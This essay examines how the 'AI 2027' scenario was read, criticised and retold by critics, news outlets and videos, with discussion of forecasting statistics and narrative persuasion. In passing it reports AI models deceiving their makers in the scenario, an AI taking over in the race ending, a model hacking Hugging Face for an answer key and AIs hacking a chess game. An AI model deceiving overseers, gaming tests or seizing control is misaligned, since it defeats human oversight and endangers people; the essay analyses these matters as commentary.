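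Being knowledgeable and open-minded therefore doesn't prevent people from overrating scenarios. Reading several scenarios instead of one may not help either, since a reader might overrate all of them. The comparison with readers of AI 2027 is limited, though, because these experts had to estimate the probability of every branch, while someone reading AI 2027 doesn't have to estimate anything.

### Getting absorbed

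People who are absorbed in a story may not stop to assess it. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) define it as a state in which the reader's attention, imagination and feelings are all focused on the story's events. They suggest that absorbed readers argue back less, experience the story more like something they have lived through, and become attached to the characters.

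The researchers measured absorption with a questionnaire of 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." Their main story came from a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed people were, the more their beliefs matched the story. In an experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers also found fewer parts of the text that seemed false.

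In an experiment with 258 people and a different story, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed. Those readers' beliefs matched the story less closely, which helps to rule out the possibility that absorbed readers already agreed with the story.

Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to its effect. So a preface that calls a scenario one of many possible futures may not limit its influence much. That is a guess, because they didn't test a warning that the story was unlikely.

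AI 2027 is probably less absorbing than the murder story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes three elements of a narrative, which are characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link those events. AI 2027 has plenty of dates and causes, but its characters are barely developed, and the people who vote on Agent-4 are unnamed.

Absorption also varies within a story. Green and Appel report that viewers of film excerpts paid closer attention at the more suspenseful moments. For most of AI 2027, the suspense comes from the rivalry with China, so readers may be most absorbed, and least critical, in the passages about the race. Green and Appel also say that readers whose own experience contradicts a story may become critical and lose their absorption. Unlike most politicians, a programmer who had watched AI agents fail at simple jobs in 2025 had this reason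 to resist the plot.

The average effect of reading a story is modest. In 2016 the communication researchers Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments. They found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, and 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 means roughly that if you compare a random person who read the story with a random person who didn't, the reader's belief will be closer to the story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

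### The most likely year and the median year

A dated scenario also gives readers an impression of when something will happen, especially if the date is in the title. Suppose a forecaster gives these odds for the arrival of advanced AI. The odds are invented for illustration and are not the AI 2027 team's.

| Year | Chance that it arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
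|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| Later | 43%, spread thinly over many years | |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year the running total of probability passes 50%. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 77% chance that advanced AI will arrive later. The median is three years after the mode because advanced AI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later.

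Suppose 2027 ends without advanced AI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The first two rows drop out, and the remaining chances grow in proportion until they add up to 100%. That gives 18% for 2028, 14% for 2029 and 12% for 2030, or 44% in total, so the median is now later than 2030. The forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything, but someone who thought the prediction was simply "2027" would think the forecaster had been wrong and then moved the date to cover for it.

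The AI 2027 team tried to clear up this confusion on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, by adding a note near the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when advanced AI will be built, and they distinguished their most likely year from their medians.

The original text already contained a warning, but readers had to open a box at the end of the 2026 chapters to see it. There the team says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, when it mostly extends existing trends, than afterwards, when AI starts to speed up its own development. In the story, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at everything within 2027. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The main story doesn't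 show this growing uncertainty, since a chapter dated October 2027 looks just as precise as one dated late 2025.

The team's median was later than its most likely year partly because something might interrupt AI progress. In their post on reactions to *AI 2027*, they imagine a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the story, but if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 66% (1 − 0.7³).

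A future with no crash, war or unrest is still more likely than any other combination. The chance of a crash with no war and no unrest, for example, is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. A writer who chooses the most likely combination will therefore describe uninterrupted progress, but actual progress will probably be slower.

The real risks aren't independent, because a war over Taiwan would probably crash the market too. If the three always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 30%. The true figure is probably between 30% and 66%, although adding other risks to the list would raise it.

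The team wasn't entirely consistent about surprises. Lifland's reason for including extraordinary events was that at least one was likely over three years. The same reason would also support including a major delay, but none of the shocks in the published story slows progress.

### When a vivid story makes readers more accurate

These experiments show that stories can raise people's estimates, but a higher estimate is sometimes more accurate. If the evidence justifies giving loss of control a 10% chance, a reader who moves from 1% to 5% after reading a story has become more accurate, while one who moves from 20% to 30% has become less so. Nobody knows the right number, so it's hard to say which readers' estimates a story improves.

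Non-specialists may underestimate the risks of advanced AI before they read a scenario. If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, they will tend to underrate anything that has never happened, and a vague phrase such as "loss of control" gives them little to imagine. A detailed story might correct that mistake, but it could also raise their estimates too far.

Tetlock's results are also less damaging to scenarios than they first appear. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to make the forecasts less accurate. But Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If a few more of them had voted for it, the experts who took the possibility seriously might have looked right, although their totals of 158% would still have been wrong. Tetlock didn't give up on scenarios. *A Better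 Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them with estimates of how probable each one is.

*AI 2027* calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go, but defends the attempt on the grounds that the US military still finds it useful to play through a conflict over Taiwan. Writing out a whole story also exposes gaps in the reasoning, as Kokotajlo has argued, but most of that benefit goes to the writers, because readers see the plot only after the writers have filled the gaps or rewritten the parts that didn't work.

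Readers can still find gaps in a story if it is specific enough, because it gives them much more to examine than a bare forecast that superintelligence is coming soon. In a critique of *AI 2027*, Steve Newman noticed that the scenario's team expected superintelligence to take about a hundred years without AI doing the research, but only about a year with it. He objected that nearly every part of the research would have to speed up enormously, and that a single slow part would ruin the timetable. Ryan Greenblatt replied that AIs better than the best human researchers could do any part of the work, so critics should focus on whether there would be enough computing power for experiments. The team reported this exchange in its post on reactions to the scenario and sided with Greenblatt.

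The team also invited sceptics to bet against them, and bets reveal more about people's confidence than a plot can. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't match the team's definition of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*. Kulveit stands to win $100 or lose $800, so the bet is a good one only if he is at least 89% sure of winning. It will be decided on how things stand in April 2028, and Tetlock is a possible judge.

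## When readers see fiction, a sales pitch or a dated prophecy

Some readers decide what kind of text AI 2027 is before they consider whether its warning is right. Critics have read it as a thriller that imitates science, as a pitch to OpenAI's investors, and as a prophecy that will succeed or fail in 2027. Most of them understand the safety message, and some share its worry, but they end up discussing the scenario's style, its appeal to investors or its date.

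### Fiction that looks like research

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, enjoyed the story and suggested that Netflix buy the rights. But Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, also calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thinks the storytelling does work that evidence should do. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified several techniques:

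- Each new AI appears without a real account of how anyone could build it. Agent-3, for example, comes from unexplained breakthroughs in memory and neuralese.
- When the technical explanation runs thin, the story turns to politics. Readers learn that advanced AI is close because the president's advisers agree that it is.
- The early chapters describe the AIs in neutral language, and the later ones describe them as if they were people.

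Marcus praises the supplement on when AI will match the best programmers, but he says it doesn't strongly support the plot. Only one of its three forecasts gives even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027, and the main story doesn't mention this.

Marcus's best-known argument is weaker. He supposes that the plot needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about four in 100 billion. That figure covers only one of the possible paths to the same ending. He also assumes that the eight are independent, although an AI that codes as well as the best engineers makes an AI that does research much more likely. If the first step had a 5% chance and each later one had a 50% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all eight would be about one in 2,600, roughly ten million times higher.

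Marcus doubted that AI agents would be speeding up AI research much by the end of 2025, and he argued that if they weren't, everything later in the story would be delayed. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that AI was helping researchers less at the end of 2025 than they had predicted in their story. But progress then sped up again, so this late step did not delay the rest. By November 2026, their team estimated that AI's boost to research was five months ahead of the story.

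The linguist Emily Bender makes a different objection, that the AI 2027 team presents fan fiction to policymakers as original and factual. On their podcast, in *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) dismissed AI 2027 as "an elaborate science fiction scenario". In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Bender (2025) later explained that writers of fan fiction borrow a world someone else invented, and that their readers already know how it works. She thinks the AI 2027 team borrowed theirs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who write about superintelligence. She has nothing against fan fiction, and she stopped calling AI 2027 "bad fan fiction" because she isn't one of the fans and can't judge it as they would.

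Bender uses the same label for a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous AI capabilities, so she is criticising the assumptions of AI 2027 more than its plot. But outsiders can follow the story without sharing those assumptions. Pethokoukis, who wants AI companies to keep pushing forward, summarised it easily. Calling the scenario fiction doesn't show whether its assumptions are true.

The events in AI 2027 are invented, including the 6–4 vote, and so are OpenBrain and Agent-4. But the plot also depends on general claims, such as the claim that training can reward an AI for seeming honest instead of being honest. Putting that claim in a story doesn't make it any more or less true.

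Some critics dispute these claims directly. Marcus denies that training models to follow instructions has given them drives in any deep sense. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He describes a language model as a fixed mathematical function with no inner life. He argues that researchers who say it has a goal are only describing a pattern in its behaviour, and that a description can't produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

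However, a system doesn't need an inner life to act in this way. A chess program will defend a piece it needs for an attack several moves later because losing the piece makes winning less likely. Safety depends on whether an AI keeps working towards some outcome when people try to stop it. Researchers can study that without deciding whether the AI really wants anything.

One LessWrong reader had the opposite complaint, that the last part of the story was too normal, as if the writers cared more about seeming respectable than being accurate. Kokotajlo had some sympathy with this. He expects the arrival of superintelligence to be much stranger than the story, but he couldn't include surprises that nobody had thought of. He also wishes critics would write their own scenarios so that people could compare them.

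Calling AI 2027 fiction may not even weaken its influence, since such labels generally made no difference in Green and Brock's experiments.

### A pitch to investors

SE Gyges thinks that readers take AI 2027 as a warning about China, and that it also makes OpenAI's case to investors. In 2024 OpenAI earned $3.7 billion and spent about $9 billion. Gyges estimated in August 2025 that, without more money or a change of course, the company would fail by 2030 at the latest. Gyges argues that OpenAI could not justify such spending by selling chatbots in a crowded market, but could justify it with research that led to something vastly more profitable.

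In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain earns $191 billion a year and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027, and its rivals never catch up. Gyges wrote that anyone raising money for OpenAI could simply read the scenario aloud.

Gyges argues that people who work at a company for years absorb its assumptions, not that Kokotajlo is promoting OpenAI on purpose. In Gyges's view, AI 2027 gives the answer OpenAI would prefer wherever the evidence leaves a question open, such as whether high scores on research benchmarks mean that an AI can speed up real research.

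Kokotajlo's defenders point to his record. He left OpenAI over safety concerns and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. A commenter who knew him before he worked there said he already held broadly similar views and had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Most of his co-authors had never worked at a leading AI company. They also say in a footnote that they hope the events in the story never happen.

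In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, Gyges replied that leaving OpenAI over safety shows only that someone disagrees with the company on at least one serious point. That person may still share most of its other assumptions, including its view of which safety concerns are legitimate.

This is possible, but an assumption that suits OpenAI can still be correct. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The best recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors.

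The story would also be a strange sales pitch, because in one ending the company's product kills people, including its investors, and in the other a committee takes control of it. In November 2026 the same team called for an industry-wide pause, which would appeal to shareholders even less.

A story can help a company whose conduct it condemns. Marcus says AI 2027 works as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic because it makes advanced AI seem close, which helps them raise money. An investor could believe the growth figures and ignore the ending. This is plausible, but Marcus doesn't name any investor whom the story persuaded.

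### Warnings as advertising

The tech critic Paris Marx makes this argument about the AI industry's warnings in general. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. A week after Coxon's warning, Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

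In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) adds that these stories make chatbots look more capable than they are and distract from the harm chatbots already do. His example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over violent content, but its leaders decided not to tell the authorities. The shooter then used a second account to help plan the attack. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), Marx called talk of AI wiping out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion".

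Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin, he explains how a sincere warning can help a company. If the technology is dangerous enough, responsible people can tell themselves that they must build it before irresponsible people do, and the danger becomes a reason to invest.

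That reasoning fits a company that warns about AI while building it, but it fits Kokotajlo's team less well because they have no model to sell and want the companies to stop. Marx's point about distraction could still apply to them, since a politician who spends an afternoon on Agent-4 has less time for Tumbler Ridge. But concern about one danger might also increase concern about the other, and nobody can tell which effect is larger by examining the writers' motives.

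The blogger Alex Wennerberg accepts that the people who give these warnings believe them, and asks why they convince so few others. At a talk for Marx's book, the audience laughed when he asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other.

Wennerberg (2026) argues in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the forecasters seem too calm to be convincing. If he expected the world to end soon, he writes, "I wouldn't be making pretty charts about it!" He finds protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe. He also suspects that people who write about the end of the world partly enjoy it, and he sees some of the same excitement in AI 2040's hopeful ending.

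Writers can't easily satisfy both Marcus and Wennerberg. Marcus distrusts AI 2027 because it is so vivid, while Wennerberg finds the same team's forecasts too dry to be believable.

### When the year becomes the claim

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a deadline, although 2027 was only the team's most likely year. When Kokotajlo gave a later date, Marcus told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could rest more easily. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was annoyed and felt misled.

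The confusion lasted into October 2026, when Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had changed his median that January from 2027 to 2034. But his median was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and by October his team had twice moved its dates earlier.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, made the first of those changes in April, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier again. Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made a much bigger change. Their forecasts are hard to compare because they cover three different milestones:

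| Milestone | What it means | How the forecast changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029. In November, the whole team thought it likely in 2027 |
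| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at almost every intellectual task | In April, the medians moved about a year and a half earlier. In November, the team gave a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

A forecaster's dates should sometimes move earlier and sometimes later. If you can predict that the next change will be a delay, the forecaster should already have made it. By this standard, the team's record in 2026 looks better than a long series of postponements would.

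The November post was subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". After a year of explaining that 2027 was only their most likely year, the team again gave readers a headline with a single date. The forecast below it applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### What the grades measure

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, something the story places 21 months after publication would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65). The 65% is not the share of their predictions that came true.

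At that pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which pushed the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates came from the pace alone, while their own forecasts also used other evidence.

The single figure hides large differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
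- The length of coding task that AI can handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central forecast. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the largest single training runs may not have grown much.

The average also depends on the method. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a worse method, gives 75%. Their July estimate was also about 75%, but that came from new data, not a change of method.

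They also judged that most of the story's descriptions were on pace. This was harder to do impartially because they were marking their own work. For example, AI 2027 said that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They counted this as correct in spirit, although they didn't think people were using agents that way very much.

By November, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It said that 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the story.

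The story was too fast on the February measures and too slow on the November one. The February figure averages many kinds of progress during 2025, while the November figure covers one effect of AI at one company. A reader who hears only "65%" or only "five months ahead" will be misled.

The November figure had also surprised the team. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the later ones mostly came from methods that did not account for AI speeding up research further.

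### Alarm that keeps rising

In the mid-2025 LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine worried that people would keep moving the date of the catastrophe without ever becoming less afraid. The post compares this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but actually repeats. Valentine accepted that AI was improving and might be dangerous, but objected to how people always talked as if the danger were getting worse.

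Valentine argued that frightening people can work when a house is on fire, because they can get out quickly, but that constant fear only exhausts everyone if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. Valentine also suspected that some people were projecting older, private distress onto AI. This would be very hard to test, and someone could be doing it and still give a correct warning.

The practical suggestion was to choose a date in advance, so that if life in early 2028 felt much as it did in 2025, people would seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Investors do something similar with a stop-loss order, an instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. They set the price while they are calm so they don't have to decide during a crash.

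The first reply objected that most people who expected advanced AI fairly soon thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028. Another commenter pointed out that surprising predictions get the most attention, and that someone who became worried because of AI 2027 might reasonably calm down if 2028 turned out to be ordinary. A quiet 2028 would be strong evidence against the timetable in AI 2027, but much weaker evidence against a forecast for the 2030s.

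Valentine also saw that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If nothing terrible happens in 2027, believers could say that AI 2027 worked, but they would need to show how. A treaty, a new law or a paused training run would leave plenty of evidence. The team's November forecast makes the claim easier to check because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If nobody slows down and there is still no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the forecasters can't say their warning prevented one.

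Measuring the frequencies of a Shepard tone shows that they repeat, even though the tone seems to keep rising. METR's estimate is a comparable measurement for AI, and it suggests that progress really has sped up. But it doesn't measure what AI will do to people, which is what most of the alarm is about.

### What a correct date would prove

Suppose AI 2027 turns out to be right about when a superhuman AI researcher arrives. Readers might conclude that it was right about misalignment too. The rule for updating a belief shows why this doesn't follow:

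new odds of misalignment = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI is misaligned ÷ chance of the evidence if it is aligned)

OpenAI's revenue was about as likely to reach $20 billion if its models were aligned as if they were not, so that figure barely changes the odds that they are aligned. The same is true of most benchmark scores and of how much computing power companies buy.

Accurate dates give readers some reason to trust the team's judgement, but extending a trend in coding scores is very different from predicting what goals an AI will learn. Earlier dates also make the problem more urgent because researchers have less time to solve it. Lifland and colleagues made this argument in November. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, a separate claim from their forecast of when one will arrive. Marcus also separates the two, since he thinks AI might never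 go rogue even if it becomes superhuman.

Models' behavior is better evidence, such as when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to look for an answer key. An AI that cares mainly about succeeding, like Agent-4, would be more likely to do this than one that shares its developers' goals. The incident should raise a reader's estimate of misalignment somewhat, though it is far from a secret plan to take over.

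For the same reason, a missed date is weak evidence about whether AI will be misaligned. A delay of several years would give researchers more time to learn how to check an AI's goals. But if they didn't use that time, or didn't succeed, the danger in the story would be the same when the AI arrived.

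## What retellings keep and what they drop

Many more people have probably seen a retelling of *AI 2027* than have read it. In a post a few weeks after publication, its team reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members also went on shows with very different audiences, such as the New York Times' technology podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme.

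The retelling of *AI 2027* with the largest known audience is a 35-minute video called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk, released it in July 2025 to bring the broader public into the conversation (*The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, 2025). The makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By 24 December the video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, according to Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). It has since passed 10 million views. Retellings have also become a normal substitute for the text. The organisers of one discussion event on *AI 2027* invited people to read the full scenario or watch one of three videos, the shortest 15 minutes long.

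These figures don't measure how much people took in. A visitor to the website may have read only one paragraph, and the average view of the 80,000 Hours video covered 29% of it. Unless people skipped ahead, at most 29% of views can have lasted to the end, and only if everyone else left at once. The committee's vote comes more than halfway through, so at most 58% of views can have reached it (0.29 ÷ 0.5). At most about a third can have reached the remedies, which come in the last few minutes. Messinger says the team also lacks good data on who watches the video or whether it changes what they do.

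### The 80,000 Hours video

Aric Floyd, who presents the video, announces the ending near the start: "it predicts the extinction of the human race. Unless we make different choices." He then tells the plot in order, including the theft by Chinese spies, and pauses at the vote to ask viewers what they would do on the committee. He tells both endings, first the race ending, which he presents as the authors' best guess, and then the slowdown ending, which he introduces as humanity "muddling through and getting lucky".

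The video presents the safety argument more prominently than the original. AI 2027 mentions the main drawback of neuralese, that people can't read it, only in a box. Floyd explains the trade-off before Agent-3 appears and tells viewers it will be important. He also says outright that Agent-3 is misaligned, which the original's main story leaves open.

Just before the vote, Floyd stops the plot to explain how the AIs went wrong. The original mostly explains this in its longest box. He compares Agent-3 to a company that chases profit until it breaks the law. He also gives real examples, such as AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, and tells viewers that this is one of the best-grounded parts of the story.

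Floyd's video keeps the rivalry with China but softens it. When he sets out the committee's choice, he adds, "This isn't about any one country being evil." In his version of the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty with the US government's knowledge, and the arms race ends. He leaves out the secret deal in which DeepCent's AI betrays China, as well as the coup and the American-controlled world government that follow. The good ending changes from an American victory to a peace agreement that leaves too much power in the hands of ten people. SE Gyges's complaint that AI 2027 makes safety and winning the same goal therefore applies much less to the video. Messinger still lists the US-China framing among the things that YouTube commenters disliked.

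Floyd ends with three takeaways. The first is that advanced AI could arrive soon. The second is that the world will probably not be ready and might build machines nobody can understand or turn off. The third is that AI is also about geopolitics, jobs and power. Only the second is mainly about loss of control, so even a sympathetic retelling gives viewers several possible main points.

Floyd's video also gives viewers something to support, which *AI 2027* deliberately does not. Near the end, it includes a proposal that companies shouldn't be allowed to build superhuman AI until they can make it safe and democratically accountable. Floyd asks for better research and policy and directs viewers to courses and jobs. The transcript published by 80,000 Hours shows that he also includes experts who think the story moves too fast or makes alignment look too easy. But he doesn't mention that the authors'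 median dates for advanced AI ran from 2028 to 2035, a range *AI 2027* originally gave in a footnote.

### The New York Times and the BBC

Kevin Roose's New York Times article, which The Star reprinted, begins with powerful AI causing havoc. Chinese spies have stolen America's secrets, the White House is rushing to retaliate, and engineers find that their models are deceiving them. Roose doesn't mention China again when he summarises the plot. He follows OpenBrain's models until late 2027, "when the scenario ends", with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue, and leaves out the vote and both endings. He also reports that Kokotajlo once put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

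An editor can change the meaning again by changing only the headline. The Financial Express in Kochi, India, ran Roose (2025) under the headline *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom*. The headline refers to the AI Futures Project, which, as the article explains, is a small nonprofit with no models to sell. A reader who saw only the headline would think that an AI company was predicting disaster, and critics call such warnings from AI companies advertising.

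BBC World Service's eight-minute film *AI2027* (2025) illustrates the race ending with AI-generated scenes. The narrator says at the start that the researchers predict humanity "will be wiped out". The slowdown ending appears late in the film, when a co-author describes it in an interview. That passage takes up about 160 of the film's 1,280 words.

The film leaves out the theft of Agent-2, so China's main role before the AI takes over is to give OpenBrain a reason not to slow down. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but others "successfully argue it's too risky" because DeepCent is gaining on them. The film also leaves out the committee and its 6–4 vote, so viewers can see that competition led people to ignore a warning, but not how close the decision was.

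The BBC's text version for Nigerian Pidgin readers, *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*, tells only the race ending and leaves out the hopeful one. It still draws a safety lesson, comparing Donald Trump's plan for American dominance in AI with the politicians in the story, who put winning first and ignore the risk of losing control. Gyges expected the opposite reading.

| Version | Endings | Main danger | Remedy |
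|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Both, and the reader chooses | Misaligned AI, with China as the reason to keep going | None recommended |
| 80,000 Hours video | Both, race first | Misaligned AI, then power in few hands | No superhuman AI until it is safe and accountable |
| New York Times article | Neither | Deceptive AI and Chinese theft | None |
| BBC film | Race at length, slowdown briefly | Misaligned AI | Slow down; a critic asks about regulation and treaties |
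| BBC Pidgin article | Race only | Misaligned AI | A critic asks about regulation and treaties |

In the BBC versions, the suggestion about regulation and treaties comes from Gary Marcus, who thinks the scenario is extremely unlikely to happen soon. A journalist who wants to end a story about AI 2027 with advice has to get it from someone else, because the scenario offers none. When the team did make a recommendation, in AI 2040, Axios ran the headline "New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence". One headline is weak evidence, especially since Axios had spoken to Larsen, but a journalist can easily put a remedy in a headline when the whole text argues for it.

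Very short versions can also keep the safety message. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, a digest of commentary, draws on Marcus to summarise the scenario, saying that superintelligence could emerge by 2027 and that such systems could then pursue goals misaligned with human interests. The summary leaves out China and both endings.

### How 2030 became 2037

Retellings have moved the date of the extinction in the race ending:

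| Version | When humanity dies |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2030 |
| BBC film, main story | Mid-2030s |
| BBC film, opening | Within five years of a utopia that is itself about a decade away |
| Free Press Journal | By 2037 |

In the BBC's Pidgin article, humans become a nuisance to the AI in the middle of 2030, so "mid-2030s" may have started as a slip of one letter. In the film's YouTube description, AI goes rogue in 2027 and causes extinction "within a decade". *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* (Kanchwala, 2025), which introduced the BBC film to readers of India's Free Press Journal, gave the year as 2037, which is 2027 plus ten. The headline promised footage of "exactly how it will happen". After two retellings, one of the scenario's two endings had become a definite prediction with a date that the scenario never gave.

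Cityview (2025), a magazine in Des Moines, Iowa, told readers that humans would realise they were obsolete by 2027, and quoted a passage about people living on a generous basic income while robots run the economy. But in the scenario this happens after 2027, and only if the committee votes to continue.

The forecasters are responsible for some of this too. Kokotajlo told Roose that AIs would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". When he and his colleagues released AI 2040, they wrote that summaries don't really do justice to either scenario, because the point was to work things out step by step. That is true, but a team that wants to reach the public has to expect most people to read only a summary.

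### What was left when Chinese writers removed China

Many Chinese writers who covered AI 2027 left out the race with China. Their coverage offers a rough way to check whether the race hides the scenario's safety message. If it does, the message should be easier to see in their versions.

The first study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, appeared on LessWrong in April 2025. Its authors searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, mostly for items from 4 to 7 April, the first days after publication. They found nine:

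| Item | Race with America | Loss of control | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era article on Sina Finance and The Paper | Removed from the timeline | In the timeline's last entry | Part of the race ending |
| Thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Discussed and criticised | Discussed | Not reported |
| Video walkthrough on Bilibili | Mostly kept | Kept | Slowdown only |
| Excerpt from the Patel interview on Bilibili | Cut | Cut | Neither |
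| Weibo post | Brief mention | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liu Wei's blog | Kept | Kept | Race only |
| "A Science Fiction Article" on Juejin | Kept | Kept | Both |
| Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | Removed, apart from a joke | Mentioned, but garbled | Not reported |
| Post on Yumiok | Removed | Agent-5 gathers power | Part of the race ending |

The AI Era article appeared in the most prominent outlets, the large financial site Sina Finance and the state media outlet The Paper. Its timeline has eight entries, of which six are about what AI can do and one is about jobs. In the last, Agent-5 is consolidating power and "humans have only a few months left to control their own future".

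So this timeline keeps the loss of control but leaves out the reasons for it. It omits the AIs lying to their makers, researchers catching one of them, and the committee vote. It also follows the race ending, the only one in which Agent-5 exists, without mentioning that there is another. The takeover looks as if it simply happens once AI is capable enough. The rest of the article gives more detail and ends with critics who call the scenario unscientific.

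The Bilibili excerpt kept only the material on capabilities. The uploader posted 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation, covering the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 and the debate about an intelligence explosion. The excerpt omits the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. The study interprets these omissions as an editorial preference for avoiding questions of control and power. Alternatively, the uploader may have just stopped after the first four sections. The study found no later instalments on the account.

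Liu Pangpang's timeline is mostly about speed, with AI research going 4, then 100, then 2,000 times faster. He kept one line about China "fully awakening" in mid-2026 and joked that this had already happened. According to the study, he made humanity's fate depend on "adversarial misalignment" between AI companies. In AI 2027, the misalignment is between an AI and the people who built it. The study itself describes this misalignment as a US-China rivalry, so the confusion may be the study's rather than Liu's.

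Removing the race therefore didn't reliably make the story about safety. The four versions without it mostly covered milestones instead. The clearest account of the safety problem came from the Juejin post, which kept everything. Its author explained that competition between the United States and China pushes both to cut corners even when they see signs of misalignment. This makes sense, because without the rival, the story loses most of the motive for using an AI that people distrust. But the post had only 24 views two weeks later.

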